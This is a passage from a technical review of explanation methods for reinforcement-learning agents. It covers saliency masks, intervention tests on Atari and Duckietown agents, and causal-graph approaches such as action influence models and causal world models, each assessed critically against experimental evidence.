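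SSINet's loss partly justifies filling masked pixels with black. If blacked-out images made the policy act erratically, the mismatch term would be high and training would move away from those masks. The returns on masked images were also high, so the policy doesn't generally break down on them. But a low mismatch shows only that the policy chose the same action on the unfamiliar image, possibly for a different reason. Suppose a car drives straight ahead when its camera image is entirely black. A mask that hides everything would then reproduce the car's action on every straight stretch of road, and the engineer would conclude that the car doesn't need lane lines there.

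Another solution is to train the agent on randomly masked images from the start, so that blacked-out images are familiar to it. The masks would then be more reliable, but they would explain a different agent from the one trained on full images.

### Formal limits on feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what explanations of this general kind can establish. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, certain attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output would change if one feature changed near a particular input.

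The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image. When the model adds up separate effects of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get on its own. Methods of this kind include SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes between the baseline and the input.

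The theorem doesn't apply to SSINet's masks, because they are neither complete nor linear. In the redundant-pixel example, the mask values add up to 0.96, but the policy's output differs by 1 from its output on a black image. In the brightness example, the policy's output is a sum of separate effects, yet the ball would get a mask value of about 0.998 on its own and gets about 0.6 with the right half present.

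That doesn't make them reliable for the same task. The mask (0.96, 0) is one of the two best masks for the policy that outputs the larger of two pixels. It is also the best mask, with the same loss of 0.0392, for the policy in the section on SSINet that outputs the first pixel and ignores the second. Raising the second pixel changes the action of only one of these policies, and nobody could tell from the mask which one they had. Part of Bilodeau and colleagues' explanation for their result also applies here. A baseline far from the input makes the attribution depend on how the model behaves far from that input.

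*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes there are several equally good models, which may use different features, so the result doesn't limit what we can find out about one frozen policy. It matters more for general claims about which features cars trained on a certain road rely on.

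Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For the turning car, this would mean changing the ball's brightness in small steps, keeping the rest of the image fixed, and recording when the car stops turning left. With the right half at 3 and the background at 1, the car stops turning left when the ball's brightness falls to 2, a threshold none of the masks shows.

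## What happens when the highlighted features are changed or removed?

Researchers seldom test a saliency map by changing the highlighted object and checking whether the agent acts differently. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims that used such maps to explain how Atari agents behave. In all 46, the researchers interpreted the bright regions as what the agent focuses on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. For one, the researchers made more maps from further games, and for the other two they altered the image.

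Some of the claims are unfalsifiable. For example, the researchers wrote that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of a result that would disprove this.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating explanations in a standard form: if certain objects are salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In Breakout, for example, agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps light up around the gap. In the standard form, the usual explanation is that the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If that is right, the bright region should move when the tunnel moves.

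### Editing the game instead of the image

To test such predictions, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the score and the position of every object. The game draws the changed screen itself, so the agent sees a complete image without the blurs or black patches that saliency methods introduce. The researchers trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps. An object map shows how much the agent's value estimates change when a whole object is hidden.

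In Breakout, they shifted the wall of bricks sideways. The region around the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't reappear. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location, which is evidence against the idea that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

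This experiment measured the maps but not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that aims only at tunnels on the right could produce the same maps, and the maps would be faithful to that agent. The result therefore refutes the explanation people drew from the map, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong about the original image.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent may have used the score as a guide to the board, since the game is deterministic and a given score tends to come up at the same point on the route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, held it fixed for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged 50 runs over the first 1,000 steps. The agent's play got worse by differing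 amounts, and jumbled scores clearly hurt it, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

This result supports saliency maps more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Changing the displayed score changed how the agent played, so the policy depended on the score, as the maps indicated. But the maps did not show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would harm the agent's play.

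The last experiment tested whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, as they seemed to. In 1,000 recorded frames, Atrey and colleagues found no such relation overall. One of the five enemies did tend to be more salient when it was closer, with a modest correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency, but the correlation shrank to −0.028 when they moved that enemy themselves. Someone who saw only the recordings could have mistaken the correlation for an effect of distance.

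Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" rather than an explanatory one, so a map can suggest what to test but can't replace the test. Their experiments support this advice. They give less support to the stronger claim that maps can't be trusted to show causal relations between objects and behaviour, because only the score experiment measured behaviour.

### TSCI's two objections

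In their paper on TSCI, the mask trained to preserve actions and value estimates over stretches of play, Shi and colleagues call this conclusion "contentious". They object that the method doesn't work for recurrent agents, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and that it stresses agreement with human inspection, when attribution is supposed to find the regions the model relies on.

Atrey and colleagues partly concede the point about memory. They tested agents without memory and say that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which could remember earlier edits. A single intervention avoids this problem. An experimenter can save the game and the agent's memory at one moment, run the agent once on the original image and once on the edited image, and compare the two actions. Greydanus and colleagues did something close to this in 2018 when they blurred only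 the latest image shown to their agents, all of which were recurrent. The objection therefore limits long experiments such as the one on the Amidar score, but it doesn't affect the results for agents without memory.

The objection about human inspection partly applies to the Breakout experiment. People chose the concept of a tunnel, and the prediction is based on the assumption that the agent, like people, treats all tunnels alike. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may divide the game into different concepts than people do. But the Amidar experiment measured reward after a change to the score, and that measurement didn't depend on human opinion.

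The objection applies much better to studies that use people as the standard. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019), for instance, compares agents' saliency maps with recorded human eye movements. The objection also applies to the overlap scores in Shi and colleagues' earlier paper on SSINet, for which they marked the "true" lane features by hand.

### Using a map to predict a failure

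Later work followed the advice to treat saliency maps as a source of hypotheses. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) calculated each object's share of an agent's total saliency by adding up the saliency of the object's pixels over a fixed set of 50 images. They did this for ten Breakout agents per algorithm, for four algorithms. The bricks' share was about 20 per cent with A2C and PPO, which train an actor and a critic, and about 60 per cent with DQN and QR-DQN, which estimate the value of each action and choose the best.

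Recolouring the bricks brought the DQN and QR-DQN agents close to losing their entire reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, did not measurably change any agent's reward. Three other saliency methods identified the same agents as relying heavily on the bricks.

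This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Amidar one, where saliency didn't predict how much an edit would hurt, because the two studies made different comparisons. Atrey and colleagues compared different edits to the same object, while Beylier and colleagues applied the same edit to different agents and averaged saliency over many images. Object size, colour and edges affect saliency maps, but they were identical for all the agents, so they can't explain the difference between 20 and 60 per cent. The comparison doesn't show what a share of 20 per cent means. The A2C and PPO agents may ignore the bricks' colour but use their positions, or they may change some actions without losing reward.

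In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues measured choices instead of reward. They trained agents on a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned nothing. That ball received a substantial share of the saliency in the maps, and in 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls, the agents sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences.

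### The yellow line

In Duckietown, action matching marked the yellow centre line and the left-hand white line, but RL-in-RL's reward-matching masks mostly left them out. To find out which method was right, Yang and colleagues removed each line in turn from the simulated road and let the same policy drive, averaging the results over 100 random seeds.

| Line removed | Effect on the car's return |
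|---|---|
| Yellow centre line | Little or none |
| Left white line | Slight fall |
| Right white line | Sharp fall |

They conclude that the yellow line is redundant and that action matching marked it by mistake. The experiment is good evidence that the car can drive without the yellow line when both white lines are present. But they removed only one line at a time, which can miss a feature the car uses if another feature can replace it. When they removed the yellow line, the left white line still marked the other side of the road, and the yellow line was still there when they removed the left white line. Removing both at once would show whether either had been substituting for the other.

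Yang and colleagues then trained a new policy on roads without a yellow line, but its action-matching mask still marked the yellow line. They write that the agent's decisions "obviously" have nothing to do with the line, since it trained without one, so the mask must be wrong.

This inference doesn't hold, because training sets the network's weights, which determine its response to every possible image, including images unlike any it was trained on. Suppose the new policy detects white lines by adding up the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A white pixel scores 3, a dark grey road pixel scores about 1, and a yellow pixel, with full red and green but no blue, scores 2. Training never required the policy to distinguish yellow from white, so a yellow line will probably affect its steering as a faint white line would, in which case the mask would be right to mark it.

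The simplest way to test whether the retrained policy uses the yellow line would be to show it the same images with and without the line and compare the steering. If the steering didn't change, the mask would be wrong and Yang and colleagues' criticism of action matching would be much stronger. Their argument relies instead on the policy's training history.

They also investigated why action matching marks the yellow line by comparing the policy's actions on full and masked images over 500 steps on three versions of the road. The mismatch was larger than on the original road when the yellow line was removed, and smaller when two more yellow lines were added. They suggest that the line helps the car locate itself precisely enough to repeat the same action, although the extra precision earns no reward.

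The larger mismatch may arise because the policy uses the yellow line for small steering corrections, or because the mask network produces worse masks on a road that differs from the one it was trained on. The improvement on the road with extra lines favours the first explanation, since that road also differed from the training road. If the policy does use the yellow line this way, an explanation of the car's actions should include it.

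The disagreement is therefore largely about what "use" means. The yellow line isn't needed for the return, but it probably affects the steering. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) measures these two kinds of effect separately. For a policy that chooses sepsis treatments, it cuts an input's connections to the network and records the change in outcomes such as the probability of survival. It also shuffles an input's values and records how the chosen actions change. An input could have a large effect on the actions and almost none on survival, and the yellow line may be a similar case. A policy depends on an input if that input affects its actions, so by that standard Yang and colleagues haven't shown that the action-matching mask was wrong.

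### Hiding frames from the stack

In Enduro, TSCI's masks most strongly marked frames 3 and 4, the latest two of the four stacked frames. Shi and colleagues tested whether the agent needs the older frames by blacking out part of chosen frames and letting the unchanged agent play.

| Frames partly blacked out | Frames left intact | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | The other three | No obvious fall |
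| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | A larger fall than for any other single frame |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2 | Obvious fall |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | No dramatic collapse |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | Near collapse |
| All four | None | Near collapse |

The agent had kept its full return on TSCI's masked images, where most of the background is dark. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the lower returns to the loss of temporal dependence, meaning the information the agent gets by comparing frames, such as an object's speed and direction.

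The table supports part of this. Any two intact frames are enough to estimate a speed, which would explain why the agent can lose one older frame without obvious harm. However, if we looked only at the single removals, frames 1, 2 and 3 would all seem unnecessary.

But when only frame 1 is intact, the agent also loses its recent view of the game, so the near collapse doesn't isolate temporal dependence. The condition with only frame 4 intact is a better comparison, because the agent has a current image but no other intact frame to compare it with. Its play doesn't collapse in that condition. Shi and colleagues conclude from both results that the latest frame and temporal dependence both matter, and that collapse is likely only when the agent loses both.

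Black patches also make it hard to say how much of each fall in performance comes from missing information. An object that disappears under a patch and reappears in the next frame may look like a sudden movement to a network that compares frames. Replacing an older frame with a copy of the latest one would remove speed information without patches, but the network would then see a motionless scene.

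Shi and colleagues also trained a new TSCI mask for each condition. When they blacked out part of frame 3 or frame 4, the new mask marked the earlier frames more strongly, which they describe as the agent shifting its attention. But the agent's weights did not change, and because the mask multiplies the image, keeping black pixels has no effect, so the marked region had to lie elsewhere. The shift may still be informative, because the older frames may become important to the agent only when the newer ones are missing. Similarly, if the braking car's siren is silent, the lamp becomes necessary, and a mask for that situation should mark the lamp.

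In a separate experiment, recurrent agents learned from stacks of one, two, three or four frames. They did better with more frames and badly with only one, even though they had memory. Because the agents learned from different inputs, the experiment shows what helps an agent learn the task, but not which frames a particular trained agent depends on.

### Agents with randomized weights

Another test keeps the image the same and randomizes the network's weights to see whether the saliency map changes. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2018. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods they tested passed fully. The others produced much the same maps for trained and randomized networks, probably because such maps mostly trace the edges in the image.

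*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applies the check to DQN agents in four games. The procedure randomizes the network one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, with the earlier ones left random, and measures how similar the map at each step is to the original. Most of the five methods passed. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, the benchmark's name for Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, whose maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized. That layer turns the network's internal activity into a decision, so a map that hardly depends on it reveals little about why the agent chose one action over another.

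Blacking out regions instead of blurring them made little difference. Measuring the change in only the chosen action's output, instead of adding up the changes in all the outputs, largely fixed the problem. Even when the last layer is random, a region that disturbs the network's internal activity will change the outputs, and adding up those changes makes the region appear important.

SSINet's mismatch term also sums squared differences over all the outputs, so it would be worth testing in the same way. This would take more work, because an engineer would have to train a new decoder for each randomized version of the policy. Passing the test would still prove little, since *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. For example, a method would pass if it always marked the siren for cars that respond to the lamp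 and something else for random networks, even though the siren is the wrong feature.

The results of the benchmark's insertion tests depend heavily on what fills the hidden area. One of the methods, Occlusion Sensitivity, slides a black square across the image and records the drop in the agent's output. In Frostbite, its maps scored far better than random maps on the agent's value estimates when the test image started out black (5.65 compared with 0.51), but worse when the image started out as random noise (0.56 compared with 0.88). *Back to the Baseline* (2025) makes the same criticism of insertion and deletion tests in general, arguing that the choice of filling strongly affects how the methods rank.

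### Planting a dependence

Randomizing a network's weights can reveal that a map has little to do with the network, but it can't show that the map marks the right feature. To check that, researchers need to already know which feature the agent depends on. One way to ensure this is to train the agent to depend on a feature they choose.

Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, with brightness encoding the action that a strong expert agent considered best. They trained one group of agents to imitate the expert on these frames, and a control group on frames whose hint pixels were random. All the agents reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play. But they could tell them apart by their saliency maps in all three games, because the maps for the agents with useful hints had bright regions over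 the hint pixels.

This is a success for the method, because the images look alike and only the agents differ. It is also an easy case, because a few pixels that encode the answer should strongly affect the output, and they are far from everything else on the screen. The map also showed the agents with useful hints attending to the ball in some frames, but the experiment can't show whether that was right. Scrambling the hints for a trained agent and recording its actions would have shown how much it relied on them.

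*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) plants dependences in a more controlled way than earlier work. It trains language-model agents on 500 general-knowledge questions, which call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for a Python interpreter. Each training run uses the same questions and adds a different cue to only one of the two sets, so any difference in the agents' choice of tool can be traced to the cue. Researchers could use the same design to test masks, since it produces agents that differ in one known respect.

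*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) builds known goals into its policies instead of known features. Its benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, and three policies trained with different rewards, one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy and predicts what the policy will do in a state the model hasn't seen. The explanation is scored by the accuracy of these predictions. This is a demanding test of whether an explanation is useful, but an explanation that named the wrong signal, such as the siren instead of the lamp, would still get a perfect score if the two signals went together in the test states. The benchmark also includes a tool that edits the state and reports the policy's new decision, which could show which signal the policy depends on.

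*XRL-Bench* (2024) replaces either the important or the unimportant features of a state with reference values and measures how much the agent's output changes, so its scores depend on the choice of reference values. It does not use agents deliberately built to depend on known features.

### What a decisive test would need

Before running a test, researchers have to decide what a correct explanation must predict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that three common measures disagree. One measures how well an explanation's scores predict the change in output when the input changes slightly. The other two correspond roughly to sufficiency and necessity, which conflict when features are redundant, as the lamp and the siren are.

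*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that would make such a test more precise. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful for a stated set of interventions if its scores predict their effects within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. The second condition rules out black patches for almost every agent discussed here. An experimenter who wants to test masks properly should therefore plan the interventions before training the agent.

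Duckietown would be a convenient place to do this. Researchers could train three groups of cars on roads whose lines vary at random:

- For the first group, the yellow line would be missing or out of place so often that only the white lines were a reliable guide.
- For the second, the white lines would be unreliable and the yellow line would always be correct.
- For the third, either the yellow line or the white lines would be missing on many roads, so that the cars learned to drive with whichever were there.

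Every car would then be shown the same ordinary road images. The researchers would erase the yellow line, the white lines, or both, fill the gaps with road surface, and record the change in steering. They would also erase patches of bare road of the same size to measure how much the editing itself affects the car. Measuring the steering is essential because a car's training history alone doesn't establish which lines it uses, as the retrained policy without a yellow line illustrates. If a car from the first group steered by the yellow line anyway, the researchers would judge its mask against the measured steering.

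The researchers would train the masks only after that, several times for each car and with the penalty fixed in advance. Because the images are identical, any systematic difference between the groups' masks must come from the policies. If SSINet marked the yellow line equally strongly for the first two groups, its masks would reflect what roads look like more than what each car responds to. Recording both the steering and the return on edited roads would test RL-in-RL fairly, since its masks are supposed to preserve reward. The third group would probably be the hardest for all three methods, because each penalizes a mask for keeping a second line when one is enough.

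## What do methods that learn a causal graph say about the policy?

Many agents receive a short list of named variables, such as a spacecraft's position, velocity and angle, instead of an image. For these agents, researchers can use causal discovery to draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to the ones it affects at the next step. Unlike a mask, the graph lets them trace how an action eventually leads to a reward. However, most of these graphs describe the environment, so they may reveal little about why the policy chose the action.

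For example, suppose the braking car's state consists of its speed, the lamp and the siren, and braking always lowers the speed by 10 km/h. A program records many transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. For each input (a current variable or the action) and each next-step variable, it tests whether the input improves the prediction of that variable when all the other inputs are already known. If it does, the program draws an arrow from the input to the variable. Finally, it fits an equation for each next-step variable that calculates it from the inputs with arrows into it.

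Here the graph has arrows to the next speed from the current speed and the brake, but not from the lamp, even if the policy brakes for nearly every red lamp. Whenever the car brakes at 50 km/h, its next speed is 40 km/h whatever the lamp's colour, so knowing the colour doesn't improve the prediction.

### Action influence models

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) drew the graph by hand and learned only the equations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which the player builds a base and an army, with four actions and nine state variables. The number of workers affects the number of supply depots only when the agent builds a depot, and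 the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when it trains marines.

While the agent learns to play, the program saves its transitions and fits the equations by regression. Each transition updates only the equations for the action taken. For example, if the agent builds a depot, the program updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

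To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the number of depots and follows the arrows until it reaches the reward variables. The chain runs from depots to army size to destroyed enemy units and buildings. A complete explanation lists every variable in the chain. To shorten long chains, a "minimally complete" explanation keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards.

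To answer "why not build barracks?", the program uses the equations to simulate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, then compares the two chains. In one example, the agent has one depot, while the simulated conditions include three. The resulting explanation is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

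The policy contributes only the name of the chosen action to this answer. If an agent picked the same action at random in the same state, the same equations would produce the same explanation. The phrase "more desirable" therefore depends on assuming that the agent chooses well.

Madumal and colleagues make the same assumption when they use the model to predict the agent's next action. The program calculates the difference between each equation's prediction and the variable's current value, then picks the action associated with the largest difference. They reason that the agent tries to follow the optimal policy and so will take the action with the biggest impact. This could work well for a competent agent, but it cannot explain a mistake.

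*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, acknowledges that the equations model the environment rather than the policy, so the explanations show "why an action would be a good idea" instead of why the agent chose it. The researchers therefore trained a decision tree to imitate the agent from its recorded states and actions, limiting the tree to as many leaves as the agent has actions. The table compares how often each model predicted the agent's action, using the best of three regression methods for the action influence model.

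| Task | Action influence model | Decision tree imitating the policy |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree does better on every task, though hardly at all in LunarLander. It is also better suited to explaining choices, since it learns from the agent's actions. But it can predict those actions from the wrong variable. If the lamp and siren always come on together, a tree that tests for the siren perfectly predicts the actions of a car that responds only to the lamp. The recordings also come from the agent's training, so they include choices by earlier versions of the policy.

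In the next step, the program discards any variable in the tree's decision that is not also on the action's chain in the environment graph, which takes the explanation further from the policy. In one example, the tree's explanation for building a new depot is that the army size is four and the number of barracks is one. After filtering, the explanation includes only the army and the goal. If the agent considers its barracks before building a depot, the filter has removed one of the agent's reasons. The filter would also remove an irrelevant variable that the agent wrongly relies on, which is the kind of dependence an engineer would most want to find.

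### Learning the graph from play

Saulières identifies the hand-crafted graph as the main shortcoming of this approach. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph instead. Their inputs are the current state variables and the parts of the action. Their outputs are the next state variables and certain outcomes, such as a crash or the fuel used. They draw an arrow from input uᵢ to output vⱼ exactly when

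uᵢ and vⱼ are statistically dependent, given all the other inputs.

This rule resembles Granger's definition, and a common cause missing from the record can mislead it in the same way.

The test uses a threshold, η, to decide whether the evidence for an arrow is strong enough. A higher η admits more arrows, which makes predictions more accurate but the graph harder to read. Yu and colleagues set η to 0.05 when explaining a trained policy in the continuous-control version of LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and to 0.4 when training an agent on the same task. An arrow may therefore be missing from the graph because of the chosen threshold.

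They then train an inference network for each output, which predicts that output from the inputs with arrows into it. The network turns each input into a vector and uses the action to decide how much weight each state variable gets. If q is a vector calculated from the action and kᵢ is a learned vector for state variable i, its weight is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(k · q)),

where the sum covers all the state variables with arrows into the output. The action gets the remaining weight. The network adds up the weighted contributions and converts the total into a prediction, with a mean and variance for a number or a probability for each category.

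Suppose two variables have products kᵢ · q of 2 and 0 for a certain action. Their weights are 0.79 and 0.11, and the action's weight is 0.11. Yu and colleagues keep only the arrows whose weight exceeds a second threshold, τ, so if τ is 0.2, only the first variable keeps its arrow for this action. One learned graph can therefore give a separate, smaller graph for each action, even when actions are continuous and nobody could collect enough data on each one. But the weight alone doesn't determine a variable's effect. The network multiplies the weight by a contribution that can be any size, so a variable with a weight of 0.11 could change the prediction more than one with a weight of 0.79.

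To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and known dependencies. For instance, one variable grows by the value of a second variable under one action, by the value of a third under another, and by a fixed amount under the rest. Some variables rise together without affecting each other. The method recovered 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0 per cent when causal discovery was run separately for each action and 90.0 per cent when the weights were used without causal discovery. These figures are good evidence that the discovery step helps, but the dependencies are those of the environment rather than the policy.

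### From a graph to an answer

To explain an action, the program either takes the next few steps from a recording or simulates them with the learned model and the agent's policy. It copies the variables for each step and connects the copies with the arrows for the action taken at that step. At the first step, it leaves out arrows into any variable that the explained action can't affect. It then highlights every path from the starting state to the rewards the user asked about.

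Yu and colleagues tried this in Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task that rewards the agent for each marine it produces within 15 minutes. In their example, the agent builds supply depots, going from 7 to 11. The number of barracks rises from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three, and the agent has 6 marines after four. The short explanation for building the depots is that it would eventually raise the number of marines from 0 to 6. This chain matches the rules of the game, in which barracks require a depot and the number of depots limits the number of marines.

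For a "why not?" question, the program replaces the action, simulates the following steps with the same policy and reports the differences. The policy therefore affects the chain only through its later actions, not through how the program explains the first one. Because the program can give reasons for any first action, including one the agent never chose, those reasons can't show why the agent preferred the action it took.

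In LunarLander, Yu and colleagues collected 150,000 transitions from a trained policy with added noise. In the resulting causal chain, the engines change the spacecraft's velocities, which then change its angle and its distance from the target. The graph has no arrows into the outcome "resting", and they conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. This doesn't follow because, as they also point out, the program had too few opportunities under this policy to learn what resting depends on. An agent that tries to come to rest on every attempt but seldom succeeds could produce the same graph.

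Yu and colleagues explain a similar gap in the Build-Marine graph more convincingly. The graph has no arrow from the number of workers to money, although human players know that more workers bring in more income. They attribute this to the agent rarely having explored building workers. In both games, the missing arrows are evidence about what the recordings contain.

### When can the data identify the graph?

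Yu and colleagues prove that their test finds the correct arrows under certain assumptions. The variables it is given must describe the whole state, and the next-step variables must be independent of each other once the current state and action are known. The independence assumption fails if, for example, building a depot costs money but construction sometimes fails without charge, because the loss of money and the new depot then always occur together.

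They also assume faithfulness, a standard condition in causal discovery that is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations. It requires every statistical independence in the data to come from the structure of the graph rather than coincidence. A fully predictable policy can violate this condition. If the car brakes exactly when the lamp is red, the lamp and the brake carry the same information, so neither improves the prediction of speed once we know the other. The test would therefore draw no arrow to speed from either, although braking slows the car. Adding noise to the policy, as in the LunarLander experiment, avoids this by making the car sometimes brake at a green lamp.

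Hidden common causes are another difficulty. *Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes there are none, an assumption called causal sufficiency. Its proof also requires faithfulness, enough data and the correct causal order of the variables, known in advance.

Even if these conditions hold, the method is practical only for short lists of variables. Yu and colleagues estimate that, for a fixed number of transitions, causal discovery time grows with the cube of the number of variables. The Build-Marine interface supplies hundreds of variables, which the researchers reduced to six by hand.

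### The policy's own arrows

Yu and colleagues prove that data from any policy that meets their assumptions will produce the same arrows into the next-step variables. This is useful for understanding the environment, but it means the graph can't show which variables a particular policy uses.

The table applies this to three versions of the braking car, assuming some noise in its braking.

| Policy | Arrows into the next speed | Arrows into the brake |
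|---|---|---|
| Brakes for a red lamp | Speed, brake | Lamp |
| Brakes for a siren | Speed, brake | Siren |
| Brakes above 50 km/h | Speed, brake | Speed |

The middle column describes a graph of the environment, and the right-hand column describes a graph of the policy. Yu and colleagues' proof covers both kinds of arrow because it includes the policy as the part of the process that produces the action. Their method, however, treats the action as a given input, so its graph omits the arrows in the right-hand column.

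Build-Marine is a more realistic example. When Yu and colleagues skipped the discovery step, the inference network gave the game clock a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots after the agent builds some. The resulting explanation was that the number of depots rises to 4 because the time is 140. They rightly call this connection spurious, because the clock doesn't produce depots, and they attribute it to the agent always building more depots as time goes on. The clock is one of the agent's six state variables, so the policy may use it to decide when to build, or it may respond to something else that changes during the game, such as its money. Causal discovery removes the clock from the explanation without determining which is true.

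Yu and colleagues argue that training the agent in the same model makes the explanations more faithful to its intentions. The Build-Marine agent learned from short stretches of play that the model simulated. Because the model had no arrow from workers to money, the agent couldn't learn from those simulations that hiring workers raises its income. The graph can therefore help explain what the agent failed to learn. But a policy that receives all six variables can still react to any of them, including those that have no effect on marines in the model.

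A program could draw the arrows from the policy's inputs to its action by running the discovery test with the action as the output. If the lamp and the siren always come on together in the recordings, the test would miss both, as Granger's does. An engineer who has the policy can instead feed it a red lamp without a siren and see whether it brakes. With six or eight variables, this takes far less work than discovering the environment graph, and it directly measures what the policy depends on.

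### Building causal structure into the agent

Some researchers use causal structure to shape what the agent learns. In Sergei Volodin's CauseOccam (2021), which Saulières lists among the causal methods, one network converts the pixels of an image into a small set of latent features, which are numbers it learns to compute. A second model predicts the next values of these features. Training looks for the graph with the fewest arrows that still predicts these values to a chosen accuracy.

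CauseOccam could remove the need to list variables by hand, but someone would still have to work out what each latent feature means. The policy can also be complex even when the model of the environment is simple. Yu and colleagues comment that the method improves understanding of the environment but gives no insight into the agent's behaviour.

Another approach, from *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* by Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), compares several training environments to find features whose relation to what happens next stays the same in all of them. Suppose buildings stand beside the lane in one town and across the road in another. The car's position relative to the lane lines predicts its reward equally well in both towns, but its position relative to the buildings does not, so the method would keep the lines and drop the buildings. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for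 certain classes of environment, the method is likely to find the features that causally determine the return. But the environments must differ in the right way. If the buildings stood in the same place in every training town, their relation to the reward would also be invariant.

Causal state abstraction uses a learned graph to shorten the list of variables. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), tests for arrows in much the same way as Yu and colleagues do. It keeps the variables that the agent's actions can affect and the variables that influence those, and drops the rest. A designer has to check that the variables it keeps include the ones the reward depends on. The car can't change the lamp, and the lamp doesn't affect the car's speed, so an abstraction based only on movement would drop the lamp even if the car lost points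 for driving through a red light.

A policy that receives only the selected variables can't react directly to any others. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such a restriction in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They added eight variables that revealed the best action during training but became noise in the test. One agent received all 12 variables, while the other, CausalPPO, received only the four that describe the cart and pole.

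| Version of CartPole | All 12 variables: training conditions | All 12 variables: test | Four variables: training conditions | Four variables: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The restriction protected CausalPPO from the misleading variables. But the researchers chose the four variables themselves, so the experiment isn't evidence that causal discovery would have found them. It also doesn't show which of the four the policy uses. Finding that out would require changing them one at a time and in combination.

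### Masks on actions

Cai and colleagues restrict the agent's actions instead of its observations. Their simulated communication network has 50 devices and 18 types of alarm, and one fault can set off a cascade of others. Each of the agent's 900 actions deals with one type of alarm on one device. The 1,800-dimensional state records the current alarms.

The agent learns the graph by acting. When it treats an alarm, the program compares what happens to the other alarms with what it predicts would have happened without the treatment. A difference suggests that the treated alarm affects the others, directly or through intermediate alarms. The program then removes an arrow if doing so improves a score that rewards accurate prediction and penalizes extra arrows. Starting from a random graph, the version using PPO raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and false arrows, from 0.19 to 0.84.

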